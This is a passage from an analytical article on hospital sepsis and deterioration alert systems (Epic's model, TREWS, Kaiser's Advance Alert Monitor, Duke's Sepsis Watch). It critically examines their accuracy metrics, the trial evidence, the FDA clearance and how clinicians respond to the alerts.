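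Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Pausing them could still have been sensible. Staff were short of time, which raises the threshold for responding. A correct alert could also have been less useful than before, which would raise it further, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infections and antibiotics don't treat viruses.

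### The 13% figure

Mirugwe (2026) writes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that staff at another major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe contrasts this with TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins with help from nurses and doctors.

Mirugwe's source for the figure is the paper by Edelson and colleagues, but the figure isn't there. That paper doesn't test the sepsis model at all. It compares six scores that predict death or transfer to intensive care, one of which is a different Epic product. (Mirugwe also treats AUROC as the share of cases identified, so that 0.87 becomes 87% of high-risk patients. The sensitivity behind that AUROC was 79%.)

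The 13% figure appears in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), which summarizes a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health. Johnson said that the Epic sepsis model had issued more than 140,000 alerts there in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13% of them. Johnson also worked on the paper that Mirugwe cites, which may explain the mix-up.

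AgileMD sells eCART, a competing product that Yale New Haven adopted, and its recap compares the 13% with a completion rate of over 90% for eCART. The 13% is a share of alerts, while the eCART figure is the share of flagged patients for whom nurses completed an assessment. If a patient sets off eight alerts and a nurse acknowledges one, the rate is 12.5% by alerts but 100% by patients. A nurse may also check a patient without clicking on the alert. So the 13% may well be accurate, but it doesn't measure how many patients with sepsis went without attention.

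### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022, four years after the first. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the ones before it. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1, according to Epic figures reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

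The study of version 2 covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems that had tuned the model to their own patients. To make the health systems comparable, the researchers found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
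| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. In the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%. Version 2 also seems to depend much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers included only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

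MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were less likely to be right than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds varied even more than the accuracy. The scores aren't probabilities (a score of 37 doesn't mean a 37% risk), so a hospital can't safely use another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

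The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before that hour ended and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and including them would lower the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

In 2026, two other groups published tests of version 2 that they had run in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. This avoids a problem in the four-system study, where alerts could have prompted the very cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. (Sepsis rates there had not changed since the new version arrived, which suggests that the problem was small.)

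Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in and around Boston. They compared three definitions of sepsis: one common in research, one for reporting hospital quality, and one for public health surveillance. Under the research definition, 5,832 patients had sepsis, compared with only 2,366 under the quality-reporting definition. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Part of the disagreement about how well these models work therefore comes from differences in how sepsis is defined.

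The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. Under the research definition it was 0.89, but in two-thirds of the encounters the patient went home from the emergency department. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and most would have been easy to distinguish from the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The four-system study also included many short visits, whereas the 2021 Michigan study covered only hospitalized patients. Comparing the old 0.63 with the new 0.92 therefore exaggerates the improvement.

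Dutta and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they used only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, apart from a small drop under one definition of sepsis. But under the research definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Doctors often order lactate first when they suspect sepsis, as they did in almost half of the cases that Kamran and colleagues studied. Wong and colleagues found only a slight drop when they used scores from before lactate orders, so it is unclear how much of version 2's accuracy still depends on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

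None of these studies can show how well the model finds sepsis that doctors never recognize. Under the research definition, a patient counts as infected only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooks is therefore recorded as not having it, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm.

### One patient, many scores

The results so far come mostly from encounter-level scoring, which grades the model once per hospital visit. A case counts as detected if the score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. But the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical patient at Michigan had 93 of them. Prediction-level scoring grades each one separately, based on whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as four hours.

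Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold for ten hours on Monday, giving 40 high scores, and the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday. Encounter-level scoring counts this as one success, but prediction-level scoring with a four-hour limit counts 40 false alarms because sepsis did not follow any of the high scores within four hours.

In the four-system study, prediction-level scoring gave a positive predictive value of 2% to 4% for sepsis within four hours. Staff would need to make 24 to 69 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis in that time. The range was 21 to 35 evaluations with a 12-hour limit and 4 to 8 over the whole stay. Healthcare Innovation reports that version 1 required 109 evaluations with the four-hour limit in the 2021 Michigan study.

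The right figure for a hospital depends on what the alert is for. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist, the figure for the whole stay is more relevant. If the alert calls a nurse to the bedside because sepsis may be imminent, the four-hour figure is closer to the nurse's experience. The four-hour figure still overstates the work, since no nurse would reassess a patient every 15 minutes just because the score stayed high.

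Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after each alert and found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most were still false.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious drawback when it tested version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital visits at Tufts Medicine near Boston. Scoring each patient once gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts per true alert, while scoring each prediction gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts per true alert. When the researchers silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

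The proposed explanation is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an alert too early. That alert counts as false, and silencing the software after it could block a correct alert just as the danger to the patient increases.

How much harm this would do depends on what staff do after the first alert. If they examine the patient and keep watching, they may not need a second one. The calculation ignores that possibility and counts patients as unflagged while their alerts are silenced. If a nurse instead dismisses the first alert as false and moves on, eight hours without another is a long time, because sepsis can worsen within a few hours.

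Tuttle and colleagues also argue that scoring each patient once makes a model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole visit. Most patients without sepsis left within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alert. By contrast, patients without sepsis in the study by Kamran and colleagues stayed for days, so the comparison probably made the model look worse.

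The prediction-level AUROC of 0.62 is an average of the results for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, although 72% of sepsis cases occurred in the first 12 hours. In the four-system study, which pooled all the predictions, the AUROC within four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86. This difference in method may account for some of the gap, and so may local tuning.

### How much deference each version deserved

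At Michigan, doctors who did not already suspect sepsis had almost no reason to follow an alert from version 1. Flagged patients had a 5% chance of developing sepsis, the same as patients in general. If a 5% risk justified a bedside check, every patient on the ward should have had one.

The alerts were right more often once doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it, but by then they added little. Ignoring a correct alert at that stage was under-trust, but this did the patient little harm because care was already under way.

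So ignoring version 1's alerts at Michigan was mostly reasonable as a general policy, even though some of them were right. Taking the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been a more dangerous mistake, since the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Staff who believed the developer's accuracy figures had good reason to make that mistake.

The same behaviour could have been under-trust at another hospital. In the four-system study, version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one site, and the MetroHealth trial suggests that its alerts could help when a team was ready to act on them. The 13% from Yale New Haven doesn't show whether staff there trusted the alerts too little, because it comes without any measure of how often the alerts were right. A hospital that still runs version 1 can check the model's accuracy by repeating the Michigan analysis on its own records, and shouldn't leave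 nurses to work it out from their experience of false alerts.

A first alert from version 2 deserves more attention. It raised a patient's estimated chance of sepsis from about 4% to 13% at Michigan, and from about 2% to 20% at MetroHealth. By the threshold rule, a response is worthwhile if its benefit to a patient with sepsis is at least seven times its harm to a patient without it at Michigan, or four times at MetroHealth. A quick examination could easily meet that standard. Giving antibiotics to everyone with an alert is harder to defend, because three to seven patients without sepsis would receive them for every patient who had it.

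Repeat alerts need a different standard. If only one in 24 to 69 high scores comes within four hours of sepsis, a full response to every one is worthwhile only if the benefit to a patient with sepsis is at least 23 to 68 times the harm to a patient without it. A nurse who has just examined a patient can reasonably ignore the next alert unless something has changed. Version 2 still misses 40% of cases at the thresholds in the study, so a nurse who is worried about a patient shouldn't wait for an alert.

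These calculations assume that responding to a correct alert helps the patient. Earlier treatment of sepsis probably helps, but none of the three 2026 studies measured whether patients did better with version 2 than without it.

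## TREWS: a sepsis alert that clinicians answered

Researchers at Johns Hopkins built another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and studied how clinicians responded to it and what happened to their patients. TREWS began running in the emergency department of a 285-bed community hospital in November 2017. By May 2019 it was running in five hospitals in Maryland and the Washington, DC, area. Clinicians answered almost nine in ten of its alerts, although nothing forced them to. Patients whose clinicians quickly agreed with an alert died less often than other flagged patients with sepsis, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

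### A flag, a page and a recorded answer

The community hospital's previous sepsis alert was a pop-up that applied a fixed rule. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses there for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept telling doctors to repeat a lactate test, even after they had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. The hospital switched the old alert off when TREWS arrived.

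TREWS uses a model trained on five years of records from three hospitals. Its inputs include vital signs, blood results, clinical notes and medical history, but not antibiotics. Leaving out antibiotics removes one source of label leakage, though blood tests that doctors order mainly when they are worried may be another. Before turning TREWS on at each hospital, the team set the alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases among past patients.

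When a patient's score crosses the threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list without interrupting their work. Clicking the icon opens a page with the patient's measurements, the status of any sepsis treatment, and a place to order more treatment. Stars mark the measurements that contributed most to the score. To choose them, the software replaces each value with the population average and recalculates the risk. If a patient's heart rate is 130 and replacing it with the average changes the risk sharply, heart rate gets a star.

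On the same page, the clinician records that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available. A nurse can also check the patient first and pass the alert on. The bedside staff do all of this without a separate team to watch the alerts.

### Many answers, fewer agreements

By March 2020, TREWS had screened 469,419 emergency visits and hospital stays and flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%). The researchers later applied automated criteria to the records and found sepsis in 9,805 cases, 82% of which TREWS had flagged. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 73% of the flagged patients within three hours of the alert, and eventually for 89%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. By comparison, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues report that most such systems either get responses to only 6–45% of their alerts or need dedicated staff.

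Alone, the 89% evaluation rate could reflect staff clicking "not sepsis" to clear the icon, and the 38% confirmation rate could reflect distrust. Together, they are more encouraging because they suggest that clinicians considered most alerts and rejected many of them. By the researchers' criteria, only about a quarter of flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians who agreed with every alert would have been wrong most of the time.

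Even so, someone who confirmed 38% of alerts at random would produce the same two percentages. The published counts allow a better test because they show how often clinicians confirmed sepsis in patients who met the criteria for it. The other three cells in this table are estimates calculated from those counts.

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician did not confirm sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient met the sepsis criteria** | 5,388 (71%) | about 2,200 (29%) |
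| **Patient did not meet them** | about 5,300 (25%) | about 15,400 (75%) |

If clinicians had answered at random, both rows of the first column would show 38%. Instead, they confirmed sepsis almost three times as often in patients who met the criteria as in those who didn't. Like Adler on the invented ward and unlike Brandt, they were telling the two groups apart.

The table probably overstates how well clinicians judged the alerts. The criteria for sepsis depend partly on orders that suggest a clinician suspects infection. If a doctor dismisses an alert and orders nothing, the patient is less likely to meet the criteria, and the dismissal is more likely to look correct. About half of the patients whose alerts were confirmed did not meet the criteria. Clinicians may have trusted the alert too much in some of these cases and correctly recognized sepsis that the criteria missed in others.

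The table also doesn't show whether clinicians learned anything new from the alert, because nobody recorded what they thought beforehand. The researchers studied how alerts affected treatment times in only 3,775 of the roughly 8,000 flagged patients with sepsis. They excluded patients for whom a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, patients who received no antibiotics in the 24 hours after the alert, and patients flagged before they had a bed in the emergency department.

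### Why clinicians responded

One likely reason clinicians answered the alerts is that there were few of them. TREWS flagged about 13 patients per hospital per day, and the 1,965 clinicians who used the page evaluated an average of 14 patients each over up to two years. By contrast, doctors at UCSF were receiving about 1,000 pop-ups a day at the time of the antibiotic overdose.

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, found that clinicians answered within three hours in 3,035 of those 3,775 cases (80%). After adjustment for other factors, emergency department clinicians were 1.22 times as likely to answer in time as those on inpatient wards. Emergency clinicians have to keep returning to the records software, so they may have seen the icon sooner.

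Clinicians who had recently answered another TREWS alert were also 1.22 times as likely to answer the next one. The researchers suggest that practice builds familiarity with the system, and that simulated cases could provide more practice. But clinicians who like the software will answer more alerts with or without practice, so this result doesn't show that practice changes behaviour. Staff were less likely to answer when their unit had received many alerts in the past 24 hours, even though TREWS never interrupted them.

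In interviews, clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and said they kept responsibility for the diagnosis. Few knew how it worked, and some wrongly assumed it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the old alert had. Not knowing did not trouble them much. They had come to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, and learning how the developers had tested it. They also had little time to look at features such as the stars.

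Clinicians wanted to examine the patient themselves. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". After early feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality team, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it flagged anyone. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues think this delay probably made clinicians more willing to accept the alerts.

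Delaying a warning until the patient has visible signs gives doctors less time to respond. But when a warning arrives before there is anything to check at the bedside, a clinician can judge it only by the software's general record. Some interviewees said they would act on such early warnings if a clinical trial supported them, or if they had seen patients develop sepsis after someone dismissed the alert.

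Several clinicians also worried about over-trust. One expected many colleagues to let a tool tell them what to do and "stop assessing", and had already seen this happen. The clinicians were volunteers at one hospital who had used TREWS for at least six months, so their views may be more favourable than average.

### Fewer deaths after quick agreement

The Johns Hopkins team's outcome study included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients, and 14.6% of them died in hospital. Among the other 2,657 patients, 19.2% died. Adjusting for how ill the patients were and how their illness presented reduced the difference from 4.6 to 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of a little over 18%. (The unadjusted rates would give 24%.)

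Nobody assigned patients to one group or the other in this study, although Mirugwe calls it a trial. All 6,877 patients had the alert, so the study compares responses to it, not patients with and without it. The slower group includes cases where nobody opened the alert or someone answered it late, but also cases where a doctor promptly examined the patient and decided that it wasn't sepsis.

Henry, Adams and colleagues studied 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had answered within three hours and who then needed a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill, perhaps because another illness seemed to explain the signs. They also dismissed alerts more often in the evening and at night, when emergency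 departments are often busiest.

These patterns could produce a difference in deaths even if the alert had no effect. Severely ill patients are more likely to die, and those who arrive on a busy night may wait longer for every kind of care. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts for younger patients, who generally have a better chance of surviving, and this pattern works in the opposite direction.

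The researchers could adjust only for differences that the records captured. Suppose that confirming the alert has no effect, and that 12% of patients with easily recognized sepsis die, compared with 24% of those whose sepsis is hard to recognize. If the hard cases make up 25% of the quickly confirmed group and 52.5% of the other group, the death rates will be 15% and 18.3%, which reproduces the full 3.3-point difference. An imbalance this large would have to remain after adjustment for severity and symptoms to explain all of the difference, but a smaller one could easily explain part of it.

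The records also miss some good responses. A doctor who sees the icon may go straight to the bedside and start treatment without opening the page. The study would place that patient in the slower group, making quick confirmation look less useful than it was, unless doctors skipped the page mainly for the patients in most danger.

Results on the timing of treatment have a similar weakness. After adjustment, patients whose alerts were quickly confirmed had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours earlier than those whose alerts were dismissed or left unanswered for three hours. A doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis will naturally order antibiotics faster than one who has decided the patient doesn't, yet Scientific American reported that the warnings had allowed treatment to begin nearly two hours sooner. When the researchers grouped patients by whether a physician had answered in time,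 whatever the answer, the difference was 1.12 hours. This comparison is fairer, though busy staff could still have been slow both to answer and to treat.

The researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, and owns shares in it. Saria, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue under a licence with the company, and the university also owns part of the company. These interests add to the case for a randomized trial by people with no stake in the product, though they don't make the findings wrong.

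### What randomized trials show

Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS one hospital at a time. The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia introduced a much simpler sepsis alert a few wards at a time, in random order. According to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software at first ran silently on all 45 wards. Every two months, five more wards would begin to see the alerts, until all of them did. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare wards with and without alerts during the same period.

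The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. This rule required no learned model. The bedside nurse and a physician both had to acknowledge each alert. The trial ran in five hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, and the analysis covered 60,055 patients.

Before adjustment, death rates in the two groups were almost the same, according to Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial. On wards with visible alerts, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on the other wards. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.85 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.93).

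It makes sense to adjust the results because the raw comparison is unfair to the alerts. Wards could only move from silent to visible alerts, so patients in the alert group came later on average, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through. In the alert group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group, and more had weakened immune systems. But the adjusted result depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. This is hard if the pandemic affected some wards much more than others, and several wards became intensive care units during the trial.

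The size of the benefit is also surprising given what clinicians did. Critical Care Reviews reports one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 140 deaths. Only 4,299 patients in the alert group set off an alert. Of these, 80.8% received new antibiotics on the ward, compared with 72.2% of similar patients whose alerts were silent. That difference amounts to about 370 extra patients treated, or one death avoided for every two or three of them, which seems implausibly high. This count leaves out patients who may have survived because they were treated earlier, but a smaller benefit near the cautious end of the interval (one death avoided per 425 patients) is easier to believe.

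Physicians acknowledged the alerts for 72.3% of the patients who triggered them, and nurses for 73.4%. Acknowledgement often led to little visible action in the short term. Of these patients, 14.2% had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10.3% when the alerts were silent, and 14.4% received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8%.

Some outcomes got worse. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest (odds ratio 1.24), of starting treatment to replace kidney function (1.20), and of bowel infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), which antibiotics can trigger. They also had fewer new infections or colonizations with drug-resistant bacteria, which antibiotic overuse alone would not explain. These results depend on the same adjustments as the finding on deaths, so it would be inconsistent to accept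 the benefit and dismiss the harms as effects of the pandemic.

A trial at a single emergency department in Thailand tested an alert based on a machine-learning model. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The difference after three hours was 5.5 percentage points. The trial is better evidence than the TREWS studies that an alert can speed up treatment, but it tested a different system.

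*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies covering 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the relative risk of death with an alert system was 0.81 (interval 0.71 to 0.91). It was 0.78 for electronic alerts and 0.86 for manual ones, such as an announcement in the department. The intervals for the two types overlap widely, so this difference gives little reason to conclude that electronic alerts work better.

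Only one of the 22 studies, the MetroHealth study of the Epic model's alerts, was a randomized trial. Most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, so better care in general could explain some of the improvement. As with kidney injury, finding milder cases could also lower the death rate without preventing any deaths. Many hospitals introduced a treatment protocol along with the alert, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may have contributed. In the largest study, doctors ordered more lactate tests, but hospital deaths did not fall.

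The evidence for sepsis alerts is still more promising than the evidence for kidney-injury alerts, plausibly because a doctor who recognizes sepsis early can treat it with antibiotics. This makes it more likely that TREWS helped some patients, but it doesn't confirm the 18% reduction.

### The 2026 clearance

On 30 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flag for sale. Medical Device Network describes the flag as part of the TREWS platform. It was cleared through the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that patients do better with it.

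The earlier device, Sepsis ImmunoScore by Prenosis, calculates a single risk score after a doctor has ordered a blood culture for suspected sepsis. Bayesian Health's software monitors patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and uses 115 inputs instead of 22. The FDA (2026) decided that these differences raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

The agency relied on a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer ruled out the cases it classed as clearly free of sepsis, and physicians reviewed the rest and found sepsis in 233.

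| | Result | 95% interval | Company's target for the lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2–84.6% | Above 80% |
| Specificity | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8–90.2% | Above 80% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0–13.2% | None given |

The software missed its sensitivity target, but the FDA cleared it based on the "totality" of its performance, including the share of individual flags that were correct. That share was low partly because only 3% of the patients had sepsis. About 19% of flagged patients had sepsis, counting each patient once.

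According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, the company says its device is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before doctors suspect it. The clearance allows hospitals to use the software on patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. But the study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so some correct flags may have come when doctors were already treating the patient. The same problem inflated the Epic model's early results.

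Hospitals may use the flag for adults from their arrival in the emergency department or admission until the end of their stay. When deciding whether a patient has sepsis, clinicians must combine the flag with their own assessment and other test results. The company has not validated it for patients in maternity units, those who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients who are not yet stable. The company must follow a plan for monitoring the software's accuracy after sale.

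The FDA's public summary gives no results on deaths, time to antibiotics or how often clinicians answered the alerts. In the company's study, the software flagged at least one in eight encounters, compared with one in 15 at the Johns Hopkins hospitals. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins were less likely to answer an alert when their unit had many of them, so a hospital that buys the cleared version shouldn't assume that its staff will answer 89%.

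## Alerts sent to a dedicated team

TREWS left each alert to the patient's own doctors and nurses, and most of them answered it. But at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, earlier bedside alerts about deteriorating patients caused a lot of alarm fatigue and didn't improve outcomes, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). Duke and some other health systems now send alerts to a small group of nurses, or to the rapid response team that assesses patients who are getting worse. These staff review the alerts first, much as pharmacists do with some drug alerts.

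### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, calls its version the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Its formula was developed from about 649,000 past hospital stays and uses blood results, vital signs, existing illnesses and time in hospital. The software sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that this threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%.

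The alert goes to specially trained nurses working elsewhere, and hospital staff don't see the score. A remote nurse reads the chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The physician can begin a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then checks that staff follow the protocol. These handovers take time, but the software is meant to give 12 hours' warning, so staff don't need to respond instantly.

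After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the system at the other 19 in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers calculated scores retrospectively for all patients, including those treated before their hospital had the system. They could then compare 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the threshold but no nurse received an alert.

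Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for differences between the patients and for trends over time, the relative risk was 0.84 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar's team estimates that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year. (Their own rate of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 patients gives about 460 for the 153,000 annual hospital stays they cite.)

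Death rates among flagged patients fell at all 19 hospitals, so one unusual hospital can't explain the result. But the rollout order was random only among the first three hospitals, which went first because the researchers expected the most deaths and transfers there. Geography and practical needs decided the order of the other 16. Staggering the launches helped the researchers adjust for trends across the whole system, because some hospitals had alerts while others did not. It couldn't remove the effect of other improvements a hospital made around the time of its launch.

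The researchers counted patients as alive if their follow-up was cut short, which probably favoured the alerts slightly. Follow-up seems to have ended with the study in February 2019, when all 19 hospitals had alerts. About 1,000 patients a month reached the threshold, so missed deaths could explain roughly half a percentage point of the 4.6-point difference.

A general improvement in care should also have helped patients who never reached the threshold, so they provide a useful check. The table gives adjusted relative risks with the programme compared to without it.

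| | Flagged patients | Patients not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Admission to intensive care within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |

Deaths among unflagged patients hardly changed, which is evidence against a general improvement in care, although sicker patients may have more to gain from better care. Admissions to intensive care fell by similar proportions in both groups, so something besides the response to alerts may have changed.

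The researchers couldn't identify what staff did differently. They found no clinically significant differences in treatments, vital-sign checks or changes to resuscitation orders. Fewer patients died even though their measured care didn't change, the reverse of what happened in the Nanjing kidney trial. Staff may have given the same treatments sooner, but the researchers had no exact record of what clinicians did after an alert, or when. They accept that a broad change in hospital culture could explain the result.

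### What screening can and cannot fix

About 34 patients a day reached Kaiser's threshold across the 19 hospitals, or fewer than two per hospital. A nurse on a single ward would seldom see an alert, so would have little chance to learn which ones tend to be false. A small remote group sees them all and can read each chart without being called away from a patient. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says this also spares ward staff unnecessary interruptions.

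The invented ward from the first section shows what a screening nurse can achieve. The software there flagged 16 patients with the condition and 98 without it. Suppose the nurse passes on 14 of the 16 and dismisses 70 of the 98. The doctor now gets 42 calls instead of 114 alerts, and a third of them are right instead of 14%. But the nurse's misses add to the software's:

combined sensitivity = software's sensitivity × share of true alerts the nurse passes on = 80% × 14/16 = 70%

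Nurses who screen alerts also can't catch a patient whom the software never flagged. At Kaiser's threshold, the software misses about half of deteriorating patients, so ward staff have to notice them however well the nurses screen alerts. The design is therefore dangerous if ward staff assume that someone else is watching. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* (2024) compares automatic notification to the backup parts in industrial systems, which prevent one failure from bringing down the whole system. A remote team provides such a backup only if ward staff keep watching too. Deaths among Kaiser's unflagged patients didn't rise, which is some reassurance that ward staff there kept watching.

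### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. A deep learning model updates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital sees the results on a tablet, reads the charts of patients flagged by either one, and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse checks that the patient gets the recommended tests and antibiotics on time.

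The team chose the alert threshold partly according to how many alerts one nurse could handle, and agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour. The department had about 200 visits a day, and in testing before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk. Two-thirds of the flagged patients therefore already met the criteria, so a call about them was more a prompt to complete their care than an early warning.

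Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. Physicians said a phone call got their attention and caused less alarm fatigue than a pop-up. The nurses grew to trust the model as they saw it identify patients correctly. They also learned to discuss several patients in one call, avoid shift changes, and mention something from the chart to show they had read it. This supports the idea that a specialized role builds skill, although interviews can't show whether the nurses became better at spotting false alerts. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped develop the programme.

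The physicians were less enthusiastic about the model. One complained of getting a call an hour after every order for blood cultures. This is another example of label leakage, because the model's inputs include doctors' orders. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whom physicians were already treating or had clearly ruled out.

The nurses' judgment was also less independent than the design implies. One relied heavily on the notes written by emergency staff. If those staff mistake sepsis for another illness, a nurse who relies on their notes may dismiss a correct alert. Another nurse said of physicians who weren't worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them." Nurses sometimes waited for more information before calling, which used up some of the time gained by an early prediction. They also warned that a nurse unfamiliar with sepsis might rely too heavily on the model.

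Screening can also become routine, and sending alerts to one nurse doesn't remove the problem of repeats. Duke's newer alert for deteriorating adults, which notifies a single charge nurse, had produced 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. Nearly two-thirds were therefore repeats, which clinicians almost always overrode in the New York study of drug alerts.

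The interviews showed little sign that emergency physicians had left monitoring for sepsis to the nurses. One physician reported being more alert to sepsis and imagined the "Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down. Some physicians worried that they could be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. That fear could make them defer to a call they believed was wrong.

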